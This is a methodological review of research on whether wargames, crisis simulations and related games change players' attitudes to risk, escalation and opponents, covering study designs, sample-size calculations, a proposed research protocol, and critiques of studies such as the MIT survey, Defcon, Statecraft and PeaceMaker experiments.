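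The experiments were small, with 31 to 56 people in each analysis. Only one, with 34 students, measured risk-taking a day later. Students who had played a racing game waited 6.99 seconds, compared with 6.33 for those who had played Tetris, but the difference was not statistically significant on the usual two-sided test. Unpublished work by Vorderer and Klimmt, who used a driving simulator, found only weak evidence of an effect. Surveys in *Virtual driving and risk taking* (2007) linked frequent play to more car accidents, but this may be because reckless drivers enjoy racing games.

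A feeling of competence may matter more than numbness. In *The effects of video racing games on risk-taking*, Stollberg and Lange (2020) assigned 120 people to play for 25 minutes a day on three consecutive days. Half played games that rewarded reckless driving, and half played games in which a collision damaged the car and spoiled the race. On the third day, the first group waited about 0.66 seconds longer in the traffic test. They had also felt more competent while playing, which statistically accounted for most of the difference. However, the study did not vary competence directly. It also had no group that played no games, so the games that penalised collisions may have made people more careful.

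If the mastery explanation applies to wargames, players who win by escalating should become more confident that they can control an escalation, and players whose plans collapse should become less confident. The comparison with driving has limits. The traffic test closely resembled the game, and none of these experiments observed anyone on a real road. Drivers also have years of ordinary driving to weigh against an hour of play, while a deputy minister whose only nuclear crisis was simulated has no comparable experience, so a false sense of competence might be easier to create and harder to correct. She would also have to apply that confidence in a real office, months later and with a different adversary, and no racing study has tested anything similar.

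### Rehearsed options and existing beliefs

Practising an option can bring it to mind sooner. Stollberg and Lange describe an earlier experiment in which people defined words that had both a risky and a harmless meaning. Those who had just played a racing game thought of the risky meaning more readily. A team that has spent a day planning a blockade may think of a blockade first in the next crisis, even if the blockade failed in the game and nobody has become more willing to take risks. A team that has practised using a hotline should likewise think of the hotline sooner, so the effect on escalation depends on what people rehearse.

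The word test measured thoughts only immediately after play, and institutions can lose what their staff have rehearsed. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency played through a simulated disaster in July 2004, but Perla and McGrady note that this did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina. Researchers could test individuals by giving former players an unfamiliar crisis and asking them to list their options before saying which they prefer. If rehearsal still influences them, the option they practised should appear early in the list, whether or not they recommend it.

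A game may also draw players' attention to things they already believed. Former players at MIT said that play had heightened their existing concerns. When a hawk and a dove watch the same ultimatum succeed, the hawk can notice that the enemy gave way and the dove that it almost didn't. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and both groups said it had strengthened their views. But Guess and Coppock ran larger randomised experiments and found that people on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read, so games may polarise players less than the older study suggests.

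A simulation can change what participants pay attention to without changing what they believe. A player who has always put the chance of a false missile warning at 1 per cent may give the same figure after an exercise, but think of that possibility much sooner when an alarm sounds in real life.

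## How change in participants can be measured

Organisers usually give participants a form at the end of an exercise, mostly to find out whether the exercise was any good. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) reports that a database search for "tabletop exercise" in October 2023 returned 418 papers, but few of them analysed data about learning, and most of the data came from feedback on the event. A review of the field, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), found only three papers on assessing participants. To learn whether a game changed a player's attitude to force, researchers have to work out what she would think if she had never played, which they can't learn from a feedback form.

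### From impressions to experiments

The simplest approach is to ask players afterwards whether the game changed their minds. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), which compared interactive and static ways of persuading people about recycling and public transport, participants said whether the issue now mattered less, the same or more to them. They also rated how convincing the arguments were, which the study treats as a record of their experience, not as proof that their beliefs had changed. Wargame players asked whether they changed their minds have to remember what they thought before the game, and those who enjoyed it may exaggerate how much they learned.

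Asking the same questions before and after an event means participants don't have to remember what they used to think. Kestin and Soares (2026) did this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, out of about 180 who attended, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest gave the same answer.

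Several things besides the arguments could have contributed to that rise. People who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he seems to want (a demand effect), and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling reduces this pressure but does not eliminate it. Answering the first survey may also have made people think harder about the question. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 could not be matched to a second one. If those 40 were the least impressed, the average among the rest would overstate the change.

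Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Suppose scores on a hawkishness scale average 50 and the scale has a reliability of 0.6, so that 40 per cent of the variation in scores is random error. People who score 65 on the first test will average about 59 on the second, because some of them scored high by luck. An organiser who invited only these people to a game would see their average score fall by about six points even if the game had no effect. Something similar happens when people sign up because a news story has alarmed them, since they would probably have calmed down anyway.

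A comparison group deals with both problems if its members start with similar scores and answer the same questions at the same times. They will regress to the mean as much as the players, learn as much from the questionnaire and read the same news. Without such a group, even many significant results are weak evidence that the game caused the changes. Scherpereel's *The Impact of Business War Games* reports significant changes on ten of twelve hypotheses about how participants approached business decisions. Chance alone would rarely produce so many, but the study tested a single group before and after the game, so it can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of answering twice.

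People who volunteer for a nuclear crisis game differ from people who don't, and may already be changing their minds faster. Random assignment removes this self-selection by leaving the choice of who plays to chance. It also allows researchers to skip the first questionnaire, since large random groups should start out alike. Harpstrite adapted such a design to study simulation games in Hawaiian high schools, testing students only afterwards so that they could not learn from an earlier test what to look for. However, one of the two student comparison groups had a lecture and discussion while the other had nothing, so any peculiarity of either group would look like an effect of how it was taught.

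Players also spend hours thinking about a subject that the comparison group may ignore. Researchers can address this with an active control, in which the comparison group does another activity on the same subject. Waddington, for example, randomly assigned 141 students to play the nuclear-war game Defcon or read an article. This design also weakens demand effects, because both groups can tell what the study is about. But discussion can change attitudes by itself, and people who read alone miss it. To isolate the effect of playing, researchers should have the control group discuss the material in teams too.

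Giving every participant both treatments suits studies of short-lived reactions such as stress. *A Serious Game for Training Civil Participation in Flood Crisis Management* (2026) proposes to put each participant through two kinds of training, varying the order, and to measure stress with questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals. The design doesn't suit studies of lasting attitudes, because the game may still be influencing people who play first when their attitudes are measured after the reading.

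Effects can fade at different rates. University XP's *Can video games change attitudes towards history* quotes a study of a Czech game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans after the Second World War. Compared with a control group, players became more negative about the expulsion by 0.34 standard deviations on general questions and 0.53 on specific ones. At a later follow-up, the difference had fallen to 0.16 on general questions, which was no longer statistically significant, and to 0.44 on specific ones. By analogy, a wargame might change a player's view of one kind of blockade for longer than it changes her view of force in general. A questionnaire on the evening of the exercise would not show how long either change lasted.

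All these designs rely on what people say. The most convincing evidence would be a difference in what they later do, but few officials ever face a nuclear crisis, and their advice is usually secret. Legislators' votes are public, but party loyalty explains most of them. At a military college, a planning exercise later in the year could substitute for real decisions, if the graders didn't know which students had played the earlier game.

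### What each instrument can detect

Lottery tasks measure risk attitude through choices with fixed odds. A typical task lists choices between a coin toss for $100 and a sure sum that rises with each row, and records the row at which a person switches to the sure sum. These tasks mostly concern money. The behavioural measures that Bagaïni and colleagues collected covered only four areas of life, including investment and gambling, out of the 14 in their data.

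Tiredness can make players seem more willing to take risks than they are. According to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), most risk tasks count random choices as risk-seeking. Suppose a cautious player would take the safe option in all ten pairs on a list. If exhaustion makes her answer four at random, she will pick the gamble about twice and look bolder, though her preferences are the same. Researchers can add a few pairs in which one option is plainly better, to count such errors, and test players after they have slept.

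Questionnaires can ask about several kinds of risk. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking, including a domain-specific scale that covers investment, gambling, health, recreation, ethics and social life. None of these domains closely resembles a military decision such as whether to blockade a port. The self-ratings shared a general factor that was stable when 109 people returned six months later, so one evening's game is unlikely to change it. The scale is still worth including because if a player becomes more willing to escalate while her general appetite for risk stays the same, she has probably changed her mind about something narrower.

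Militant-assertiveness scales come closer to the subject. Respondents rate how far they agree, for example, that a country must show resolve or others will take advantage of it. *Mass Public Decisions on Go to War* (Herrmann, Tetlock and Visser, 1999) reports a national survey in which Americans' general preference for assertive or accommodating policies consistently shaped their views on using force. But a higher score need not mean a greater taste for risk. *Hawks Become Us* reports surveys that link militant attitudes to a sense that one's own state is stronger than others. A player might therefore score higher just from having spent a day commanding a superpower's navy, or lower from having played a small state under siege.

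The wording of a question can also affect the answers. YouGov found that using the labels "hawk" and "dove" changed how some Americans answered a question about military force. In a multinational class, translation and national politics make measurement harder. Gravelle, Reifler and Scotto, in *The Structure of Foreign Policy Attitudes among Middle Power Publics*, tested 14 questions in six countries. They warn against comparing nationalities on any single question, because people in different countries may understand it differently. Several questions on the same attitude are also more reliable than one.

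Researchers can measure choices directly by describing a crisis and asking players which step on an escalation ladder they would recommend, much as Johnson and colleagues scored each response from concession to attack. The scores are less exact than they look, since the step from negotiating to attacking is surely bigger than the one from conceding to negotiating. The follow-up should use a crisis that players haven't seen, or they may only repeat the answer that worked in the game. Researchers also need to swap the order of the two crises for half the participants, in case one is more alarming than the other.

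Researchers can't tell from a player's choice of rung why she chose it, so they also need to ask the questions described earlier, about how likely the opponent is to back down and how much damage a clash would do. They can also ask what chance of the opponent backing down she would need before recommending the step. If only that answer changes after a game, she has come to weigh the gains and losses differently.

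Asking participants for a number measures change better than asking them to choose from broad ranges. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", so an official whose estimate of the chance of nuclear war tripled from 1 to 3 per cent would have shown no change.

Nobody knows the true chance that an imaginary opponent will back down, so researchers can compare a player's estimate with her earlier one but can't mark it right or wrong. Factual questions can show whether a game has made her overconfident in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* asked officials for the probability that statements about world affairs were true and gave each official a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. Giving 0.75 to a true statement scores 0.0625 on that statement. Someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25,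 and the officials did worse, averaging 0.280. A game that taught players to trust their own foresight should raise their scores.

Researchers could infer attitudes from play instead of using a questionnaire, but this risks confusing in-game behaviour with effects that carry over outside the game. In *Eternagram* (2024), a text adventure about climate change, players' choices correlated with their attitudes both afterwards (0.39) and beforehand (0.28), but only the first correlation was statistically significant. Playing may have brought attitudes into line with choices, but the study was too small to show that the two correlations differ.

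Interviews are better than questionnaires at finding reasons that researchers didn't anticipate. A player may explain that she recommended a blockade because a colleague had once been through one. But she may also make her reasons sound neater than they were, or invent them, especially if the interviewer helped to run the game. Ethnographers, who spend months among the people they study, can watch socialisation happen, such as when a newcomer starts to say "exchange" instead of "nuclear war", or when people stop objecting to a casualty figure. But they can't see how the same newcomer would have changed in another office, and they may pick up the group's habits themselves.

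### How many people a study needs

Studies need large samples to detect small effects. Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023), in *Video Games and Attitude Change*, pooled studies of narrative video games and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations on participants' stated attitudes. They judged half of the studies to be at high risk of bias. A study of wargames might reasonably aim to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or six points on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 20.

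Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning that if the difference is real they will find it four times out of five. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each arm (each of the two groups under comparison) is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175.

If the true effect were 0.24 standard deviations, a study would need 273 people in each group to detect it reliably. An organiser with 30 people, half of them in a control group, could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which would be an unusually large effect for a one-day exercise.

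This calculation is for people who play alone. Teammates' answers are not independent, so researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each team and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between teams. With teams of five and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, which raises the requirement to 315 people, or 63 teams, in each arm. If researchers ignored these teams in their analysis, a test meant to give false positives 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect would give them about 14 per cent of the time.

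| Assumptions | Teams per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays alone | None | 175 |
| Teams of five, ρ = 0.2 | 63 | 315 |
| The same, adjusting for earlier answers that correlate at 0.6 with later ones | 51 | 255 |
| The same, and 30 per cent of people skip the follow-up | 57 | 285 |

A baseline questionnaire reduces the sample size needed because it accounts for some of the differences between individuals. It helps less with differences between teams, because a player's answers beforehand can't predict how her team's discussion will go. The dropout rate in the last row is realistic, since Kestin and Soares lost nearly a third of their initial respondents in a single evening.

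A noisy measure further increases the number of participants a study needs. If a game changes people's real risk attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, the difference measured by a lottery task with a reliability of 0.25 will be only 0.15 standard deviations, and the study will need about 700 people per arm even if they all play alone. With a self-rating that has a reliability of 0.61, it will need about 290 per arm.

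Measuring many outcomes and reporting whichever changed makes false positives more likely. If a game has no effect and a researcher runs eleven independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. Dividing the significance level by eleven would correct for this, but it would raise the number of participants needed from 175 to about 300. The researcher can keep the sample smaller by naming one main outcome in advance and treating the rest as leads for later work.

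Splitting the sample into groups also increases the number of tests. In Kestin and Soares's survey, nine of the 15 people who knew a little about AI risk raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. The experts' result depends on two people, and Kestin and Soares call it tentative, so it does not establish that expertise protects people from persuasion.

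Most large wargames cannot meet these numbers. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, considers a single run of a complex operational game a poor way to test hypotheses and recommends smaller games that researchers can repeat. Games that give players more options also need larger samples, according to *Wargames as Data*.

### A protocol for an exercise organiser

Military colleges are the best place to find enough officials for a study. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* recruited 1,894 through four colleges, in nineteen sessions averaging about 100 people. Taking part was voluntary, but the surveys were part of the curriculum and participants received feedback on their own biases, and in most classes more than 90 per cent agreed. Participants were available for only one survey, so a study with a follow-up would need a college to agree to give up more class time.

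The plan below tests whether a one-day crisis game changes how participants judge escalation six months later. It needs about 600 people in six classes, which allows for some dropout.

1. Register the main outcome publicly before starting. A good choice is the highest rung a participant recommends in an unfamiliar written crisis at the six-month follow-up. List probability estimates, a militant-assertiveness scale and a short risk questionnaire as secondary outcomes.

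2. Get approval from an ethics board and let the college check every question for classified or sensitive material. Ask for consent separately from course enrolment. Tell participants that the study concerns judgement in crises and includes later surveys, but don't say which way you expect them to change. Nobody who grades or promotes them should learn who declined.

3. Give each participant a code, and have an office outside the chain of command keep the list that links codes to names. Leave out nationality, as the earlier study did because it would have identified many people. Don't publish results for groups of fewer than ten, and remove identifying details from interviews.

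4. Run the baseline survey two weeks before the exercise. Then form teams of five at random and assign half the teams in each class to play, also at random.

5. Have the playing teams complete the game and its debrief in one day. The next day, give each of the other teams the written record of one game, without names, to read and discuss for the same length of time. Both groups then learn of the same attacks, concessions and casualties, but only one has chosen them. Ask players not to talk about the game until the readers have finished, since gossip would shrink the difference between the groups.

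6. Survey everyone two days later, after they have rested, and again at six months. The college should send the last survey, so that it doesn't remind people of the game's organisers. Interview about 20 people from each group, using an interviewer who doesn't know who played.

7. Collect the plans that participants write in an ordinary exercise later in the year, with their permission, and have graders who don't know the groups place each plan on the escalation ladder.

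8. Analyse people in the groups to which chance assigned them, even if they missed the day, and take account of their teams. Compare the baseline answers of those who dropped out with the answers of those who stayed. Publish the result whether or not the game had an effect.

9. Hold back individual feedback until the final survey. In the study of officials, those who first read about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not, so early feedback could change the judgements the researchers are trying to measure. Once everyone has answered, send the feedback, let the reading teams play the game if they wish, and destroy the list of names.

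## What studies of former players and before-and-after surveys have found

Researchers have surveyed former players and tested students before and after a game, but on a much smaller scale than that plan requires. Most measured attitudes in the same session as the game or at the end of a university course. The main exception is a 1965 survey, whose respondents included military staff and diplomats who had played up to six years earlier.

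### What players at MIT remembered

Between 1958 and 1964, Lincoln Bloomfield and his colleagues at MIT ran nine political-military exercises with 148 senior participants. For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) tried to survey all of them by interview or post, and 82 replied. Of these, 23 worked for the army, navy or air force, 13 worked elsewhere in government, and most of the others were academics.

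Seventy-seven people answered a question about whether they had been more or less willing to take risks in the game than they would normally have expected. Of these, 25 said more, 9 said less and 43 noticed no difference. Answers about aggression were similar. Of 79 people, 25 said they had acted more aggressively than expected, 10 said less and 44 said neither. If people who noticed a difference were equally likely to notice it in either direction, splits this uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so the lean towards boldness is probably not due to chance.

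However, both questions concerned behaviour during the game, so the answers cannot show whether anyone was bolder afterwards. Respondents were also comparing their conduct with what they had expected of themselves, and someone playing a Soviet leader might have been more aggressive than they expected because the role demanded it. A fifth of the roles respondents had filled were Soviet, and another quarter were on the control team, which ran the game instead of playing a government. Barringer and Whaley did not report the answers by role, so it is unclear how much of the extra aggression came from people playing America's enemies.

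Most of the players thought the games had been good for them. Eighteen of the 25 people interviewed could name a striking lesson about policy, and ten had thought further about the problem in their game. The experience led one interviewee to see President Kennedy's reported emotional detachment during the Cuban missile crisis as "a major prerequisite for a great diplomat or statesman". Because games mainly heightened players' existing concerns, Barringer and Whaley concluded that a game would be only as beneficial or dangerous as the ideas its players brought to it.

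Critics at the time worried that an official who had played through a crisis would see fewer options if a similar one occurred. Of 73 former players, 56 thought such an official would see more options and three thought fewer. These were opinions about other people, given mostly by people who had enjoyed playing, and MIT was evaluating its own games.

Barringer and Whaley tried to check these opinions with 14 questions about hypothetical events from the first eight games, such as a civil war in Angola or a revolt in Iran. They compared respondents who had played the relevant game with all the others and reported no significant differences. They took this as evidence that playing does not narrow a person's choices in a similar crisis.

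The evidence is weak. Everyone in the comparison group had taken part in other MIT exercises, so the test could not detect effects the games had in common. Most of the questions were about what would happen or what Washington would do, not what the respondent would advise. Only five to fourteen people who had played the relevant game answered each question. With eight players and about 60 others, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 50 percentage points or more.

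In Barringer and Whaley's study, all eight people who had played the Angola game expected a civil war there to set off a chain reaction across Black Africa, as it had in the game, compared with 34 of the 62 others. Similarly, five of seven players of a game about Israel thought Washington would do what it had done in their game, compared with 13 of 56 others. Barringer and Whaley appear to have made a mistake in their statistics for Angola, because they put the probability of getting such a difference by chance at .15, but their chi-square of 5.41 corresponds to about .02 when two groups choose between two answers.

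Critics would have predicted these two results, but not some of the others. In the Iran game both superpowers had sent troops, yet none of its eight players thought this likely in reality, compared with 12 of the 60 others. With 14 questions, one or two striking differences could easily arise by chance. The survey therefore doesn't show whether playing a crisis makes people expect the same outcome in real life.

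### Playing a nuclear war and reading about one

A randomised experiment with students is a better test of whether play changes attitudes. It used Defcon, a computer game in which the player watches a nuclear war on a dark world map, as if from a bunker. The player places missile silos, ships and bombers, then launches them at enemy cities. Each hit produces a soft white flash and a death count, while people cough and a woman cries in the background. The designers wanted to convey the horror of a war that nobody could win, although the score depends on how many of the enemy the player kills.

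Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, in *Education from inside the bunker*, randomly assigned 141 students to play Defcon for about an hour or to read news articles about nuclear weapons for 45 minutes. The students rated 12 statements on a five-point scale before and after the activity. Total scores could range from 12 to 60, and higher scores were meant to indicate more negative attitudes to nuclear war. The averages below exclude two students with missing answers.

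| Group | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 players | 35.75 | 38.65 | 2.90 |
| 71 readers | 35.87 | 39.64 | 3.77 |

Waddington and colleagues report that the readers' larger rise was statistically significant (F(1,126) = 2.04, p = .03). But an F of 2.04 with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about .16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the F is correct, the data are compatible with the articles adding up to two points more than the game, or the game adding up to about a third of a point more than the articles. This is evidence against the idea that making decisions in a game affects people far more than reading does, at least for an hour of solitary play.

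It is harder to know whether either activity changed attitudes at all, because there was no control group that did neither. The researchers also reworded the statements for the second questionnaire to stop students from repeating their earlier answers. The first version included "I have never really worried about nuclear war", while the second had a statement that the student worried a lot. Someone who worries occasionally would disagree with both statements and so appear to have become calmer.

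A question about nuclear power plants had an even larger effect on the totals. Students first judged whether it was a good idea for Canada to supply them to other countries, and later whether it was not a good idea. Readers' scores on this item rose by 1.49 points and players' by 0.84, far more than on any other item. The change in wording, or a failure to reverse the scoring of the first version, is a more likely cause than a change in students' opinions. Without this item, the readers' total rises by about 2.3 points and the players' by about 2.1, so the increases are almost identical.

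The groups did differ on two statements about war itself. Players became slightly less inclined to expect a nuclear war within ten years, and readers more inclined. Players also became a little more pessimistic about surviving such a war, and readers a little less. Waddington and colleagues suggest that the game made nuclear war look so catastrophic that players thought governments would avoid it. An official who reasoned this way might feel safer making a threat, because she would expect the other side to avoid war too. But even if neither activity had any effect, two or more of 12 independent statements would show significant differences about 12 per cent of the time.

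Experience with video games may also matter. Among students who often played them, average concern hardly changed after Defcon (35.74 to 36.22) but rose by 3.5 points after the articles. Among those who seldom played, it rose by 4.5 points after Defcon and 2.8 after the articles. If this pattern is real, simulations would most affect people who are new to them, as many senior officials are. However, the Defcon group included only 13 students who seldom played. According to the study's abstract, women's attitudes also changed more than men's, but the most unusual result, a fall in concern from 36.00 to 30.25, came from four women.

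Waddington and colleagues also interviewed 20 people who had played Defcon. Many connected the game with reality and found it disturbing, although others thought it boring or far-fetched. Several noticed and disliked the kind of detachment that critics of wargames fear will numb players. One found Defcon worse than shooting games, in which a player who kills also risks being shot, because in Defcon "you're controlling other people's lives" from relative safety. The interviewers had asked whether the game made players more worried and whether playing it was wrong, so the questions may have prompted some of these reflections.

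The experiment measured concern about nuclear weapons, which may have little to do with how a person would act in a crisis. The researchers also did not contact the students again, so any change may not have lasted beyond the session.

### Whether hawks and doves move towards the middle

Statecraft, an online simulation for university courses, runs for several weeks. Teams of students govern imaginary countries, producing resources each turn and spending them on armies, hospitals or research (Raymond, 2014, *Can't Get No (Dis)Satisfaction*). They can trade with their neighbours or attack them, and must keep domestic groups such as nationalists and environmentalists from rioting.

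Saiya, a political scientist, examined how the Statecraft simulation affected undergraduates' foreign-policy attitudes. Students' preferences did not generally change, but those who started out very hawkish or very dovish became more moderate. This finding would be important if the simulation caused the change. Hawkish students might see more value in restraint after an invasion bankrupted their country, and dovish students might see more value in having an army after they lost a province.

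Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because hawks and doves would both score closer to the average the second time even if nobody had changed their mind. Saiya found no sign that individual characteristics made students who did not take part favour more hawkish or dovish policies by the end of the semester. But testing for regression to the mean requires checking whether non-players who started with extreme views moved towards the middle by the same amount as players who did.

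Even without such a comparison, the scores could help show whether Statecraft moderated students. If it did, the scores of the whole class should be less spread out after the simulation. Regression to the mean leaves the spread unchanged, because as some students' scores move in from the extremes, others move out to replace them. A researcher could also look up the first scores of the students who were most hawkish on the second test. If those scores were closer to the middle, measurement error would be at least part of the explanation.

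The lack of an average shift fits what is known about Statecraft's incentives. Some instructors had complained that the simulation rewards the pursuit of power. In *Assessing Bias in the Statecraft IR Simulation*, Smith and Michelsen (2019) grouped students by whether they held realist views, which stress power and security, or idealist views, which stress cooperation. Over 13 runs, the realist teams did not score significantly more points than the idealist teams. Students therefore had no consistent reason to conclude that aggression works, and a simulation with different scoring might have changed their attitudes.

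Other research on Statecraft gives a reason to doubt what players say they have learned. *The Effects of Simulations on Global Empathy* (Raymond, Jacques and Medeiros, 2016) describes a class that played Statecraft and then five negotiation games about humanitarian crises. Of the 18 students who completed an evaluation, all said the course had given them a stronger understanding of the diversity of human experience, and 16 said it had improved their decision-making. Yet the 14 who took a test of global empathy at the start and end of the course showed no significant gain on any of its eight questions. For example, the time they were willing to give to a project promoting the rights of people abroad fell from 5.3 hours a month to 4.2, though this fall could be due to chance.

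Fourteen students are too few to rule out a modest improvement, and the test covered volunteering and voting as well as empathy. In an earlier study of a class of 34, Raymond tested whether practice in Statecraft would change how students judged decisions. People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even if luck determined the result, and Raymond hoped that repeated practice would weaken this habit. The data showed no obvious connection between the simulation and students' views of their own decision-making. Former players at MIT who said that games enrich a planner's thinking may likewise have been sincere but wrong.

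Gilmore (2015) drew the most alarming conclusion of these studies from some of the weakest evidence. For a master's thesis, *Gaming and Aggressive Tendencies*, Gilmore surveyed 40 people before and after they played paintball in Springfield, Missouri. All but three were men, most had played before, and there was no comparison group. Paintball involves physical competition and some tactics, but nobody plays a government or has to weigh a threat.

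Only one of Gilmore's eleven comparisons was statistically significant, although the abstract reports "several surprising aggressive changes" in political attitudes. Making that many comparisons makes a false positive quite likely. In the significant comparison, players favoured a somewhat tougher response to the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in the Middle East and North Africa in late 2010. Their average answer on a four-point scale rose from 2.08 to 2.53 (p = .029). None of the answer options involved military force.

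Eight of the other ten comparisons leaned towards less aggression after paintball, but none significantly. Support for drone strikes, for example, fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.03.

Gilmore also writes in the abstract that players were in a more aggressive emotional state afterwards. Before the game, 37 of the 40 players described themselves as happy and the other three as frustrated or fearful. Afterwards, 37 described themselves as happy, two as angry and one as surprised. Gilmore points to a strong correlation between the two sets of answers, but this means that people tended to give the same answer twice, which is evidence against a change.

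### Attitudes to the opponent

Games about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict have shown the clearest experimental effects, which are on how players see the two sides. In the computer game PeaceMaker, a player acts as the Israeli prime minister or the Palestinian president and responds to events with diplomatic, economic or military measures. An experiment described in the paper *PeaceMaker* randomly assigned 68 American students to play one of these roles for 20 minutes. The students rated both peoples on a seven-point scale before and after playing, and the analysis included 58 students after excluding outliers.

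| Role | Attitude to Israelis | Attitude to Palestinians |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian president | 3.92 to 3.42 | 3.77 to 4.03 |
| Israeli prime minister | 4.08 to 4.05 | 3.54 to 3.69 |

Students who played the Palestinian president came to think less well of Israelis, by about one standard deviation, while the opinions of those who played the Israeli prime minister hardly changed. Because students were assigned roles at random, the role very likely caused this difference. It is less clear that playing the Palestinian president made students warmer towards Palestinians, since ratings of Palestinians rose in both groups and the two increases did not differ significantly.

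*Playing their game*, a larger experiment with 172 participants, found that PeaceMaker players in both roles became more negative about the opposing side after playing for 20 minutes. This conflicts with the hope that simulated diplomacy teaches people to sympathise with their opponents. The players seem to have sympathised with the side they were given.

If the same happens in wargames, players could become more hawkish without their attitude to risk changing. An official who spent a day as an American adviser in a Taiwan game might leave with a worse opinion of China, even if the game also convinced her that a war would be ruinous. Someone who played a Chinese leader might become more critical of American conduct. But most of the American students presumably had no personal stake in the conflict, and an official's views may be much harder to change.

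The change also seems to have been rather superficial. The *PeaceMaker* study used a second test in which students briefly saw a photograph of an Israeli or a Palestinian and then said whether an unrelated Chinese character looked pleasant. People who feel warmly towards the person in the photograph tend to like the character more. Playing the game did not significantly change these reactions. Students may have revised their opinions without changing their instinctive feelings, or some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

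Cuhadar and Kampf (2014), in *Learning about Conflict and Negotiations through Computer Simulations*, had American, Turkish, Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian students play PeaceMaker. Studies of this kind have had mixed success in getting players to see both sides of a conflict, particularly when the players belong to one of them.

In *Role-Taking and Attitude Change in a Computerized Simulation of the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, Kampf divided 240 Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian students at random into four groups. Three groups played the game Global Conflicts, as an Israeli, a Palestinian or a Western reporter, and the fourth did not play. Students who played the Western reporter became more balanced in their attitudes. More distant roles, such as mediator or journalist, may therefore help in other exercises, although a reporter makes none of the decisions that are supposed to make wargames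 powerful.

The subject of the game seems to matter as well as the role. In *Do computer games enhance learning about conflicts*, Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian students changed their attitudes after playing a Global Conflicts scenario about their own conflict, but Guatemalans who played one about Guatemala did not. The scenarios used the same software and format, so a finding about one crisis game may not apply to another, even a similar one.

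Few such studies exist. Nicolaidou and Kampf (2024), in *Serious games, knowledge acquisition and conflict resolution*, say that evaluations of how well games teach people about conflict and peace are severely lacking. Most of the existing evaluations tested students who played alone at a computer, so they do not measure the influence of colleagues, rank or a long debrief, any of which could strengthen or reverse a game's effect on players.

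### The evidence compared

| Study | Design | Participants | Direction and size | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barringer and Whaley | Survey of former players, with no earlier measurement | 82 academics, military staff, officials and others | During play, 25 took more risks than expected and 9 fewer; 25 were more aggressive and 10 less | Up to six years after play |
| Waddington and colleagues | Random assignment to Defcon or news articles | 139 students analysed | Concern rose by 2.90 points among players and 3.77 among readers; no significant difference | Same session |
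| Saiya | Attitudes before and after Statecraft | Undergraduates | No general change; strong hawks and doves became more moderate | End of the semester |
| Raymond and colleagues | Before and after a course with simulations, no control group | 14 students | No significant gain in empathy | End of the semester |
| Gilmore | Before and after paintball, no control group | 40 players | One of eleven answers became more aggressive, by 0.45 on a four-point scale | Same day |
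| *PeaceMaker* | Random assignment to one of two leaders | 58 students analysed | Attitudes to Israelis fell by 0.50 on a seven-point scale in the Palestinian role and 0.03 in the Israeli role | Same session |
| *Playing their game* | Random assignment to one of two leaders | 172 people | Both roles became more negative about the other side | After 20 minutes of play |
| Kampf | Random assignment to one of three roles or no play | 240 Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian students | Players in the distant role became more balanced | After play |

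## Repeated gaming in professional life: players, designers and sponsors

In April 1956 Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, helped to referee a month-long game about the Cold War. About 25 years later he was running the Pentagon office that compares American forces with those of rivals. Two defence analysts, Phillip Karber and Paul Bracken, later told War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, that while there he helped persuade the defence secretary to set up the strategy group that created Proud Prophet, a large nuclear wargame. Most experiments on the effects of games have tested students who played for an hour or less. Someone like Marshall spends decades among people who play, design and pay for games, so small changes in his attitudes to risk and escalation could add up, or later experience could cancel them out.

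### Learning the language of nuclear strategy

Critics say that defence institutions socialise their members, teaching them the group's language, assumptions and norms through repeated participation. The best-known account is *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987). In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control. She was appalled by how calmly the lecturers discussed nuclear war, and stayed at the university's defence centre for a year to find out how they could think that way.

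At first, euphemisms such as "countervalue attacks" for the destruction of cities shocked her. Then she learned the acronyms, found them fun to say and enjoyed the feeling of control they gave her. When she asked questions in plain English, the analysts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she switched to their vocabulary. That vocabulary had no words for some of her concerns. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons. She found she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. The more of these conversations she had, the "less frightened" she was of nuclear war.

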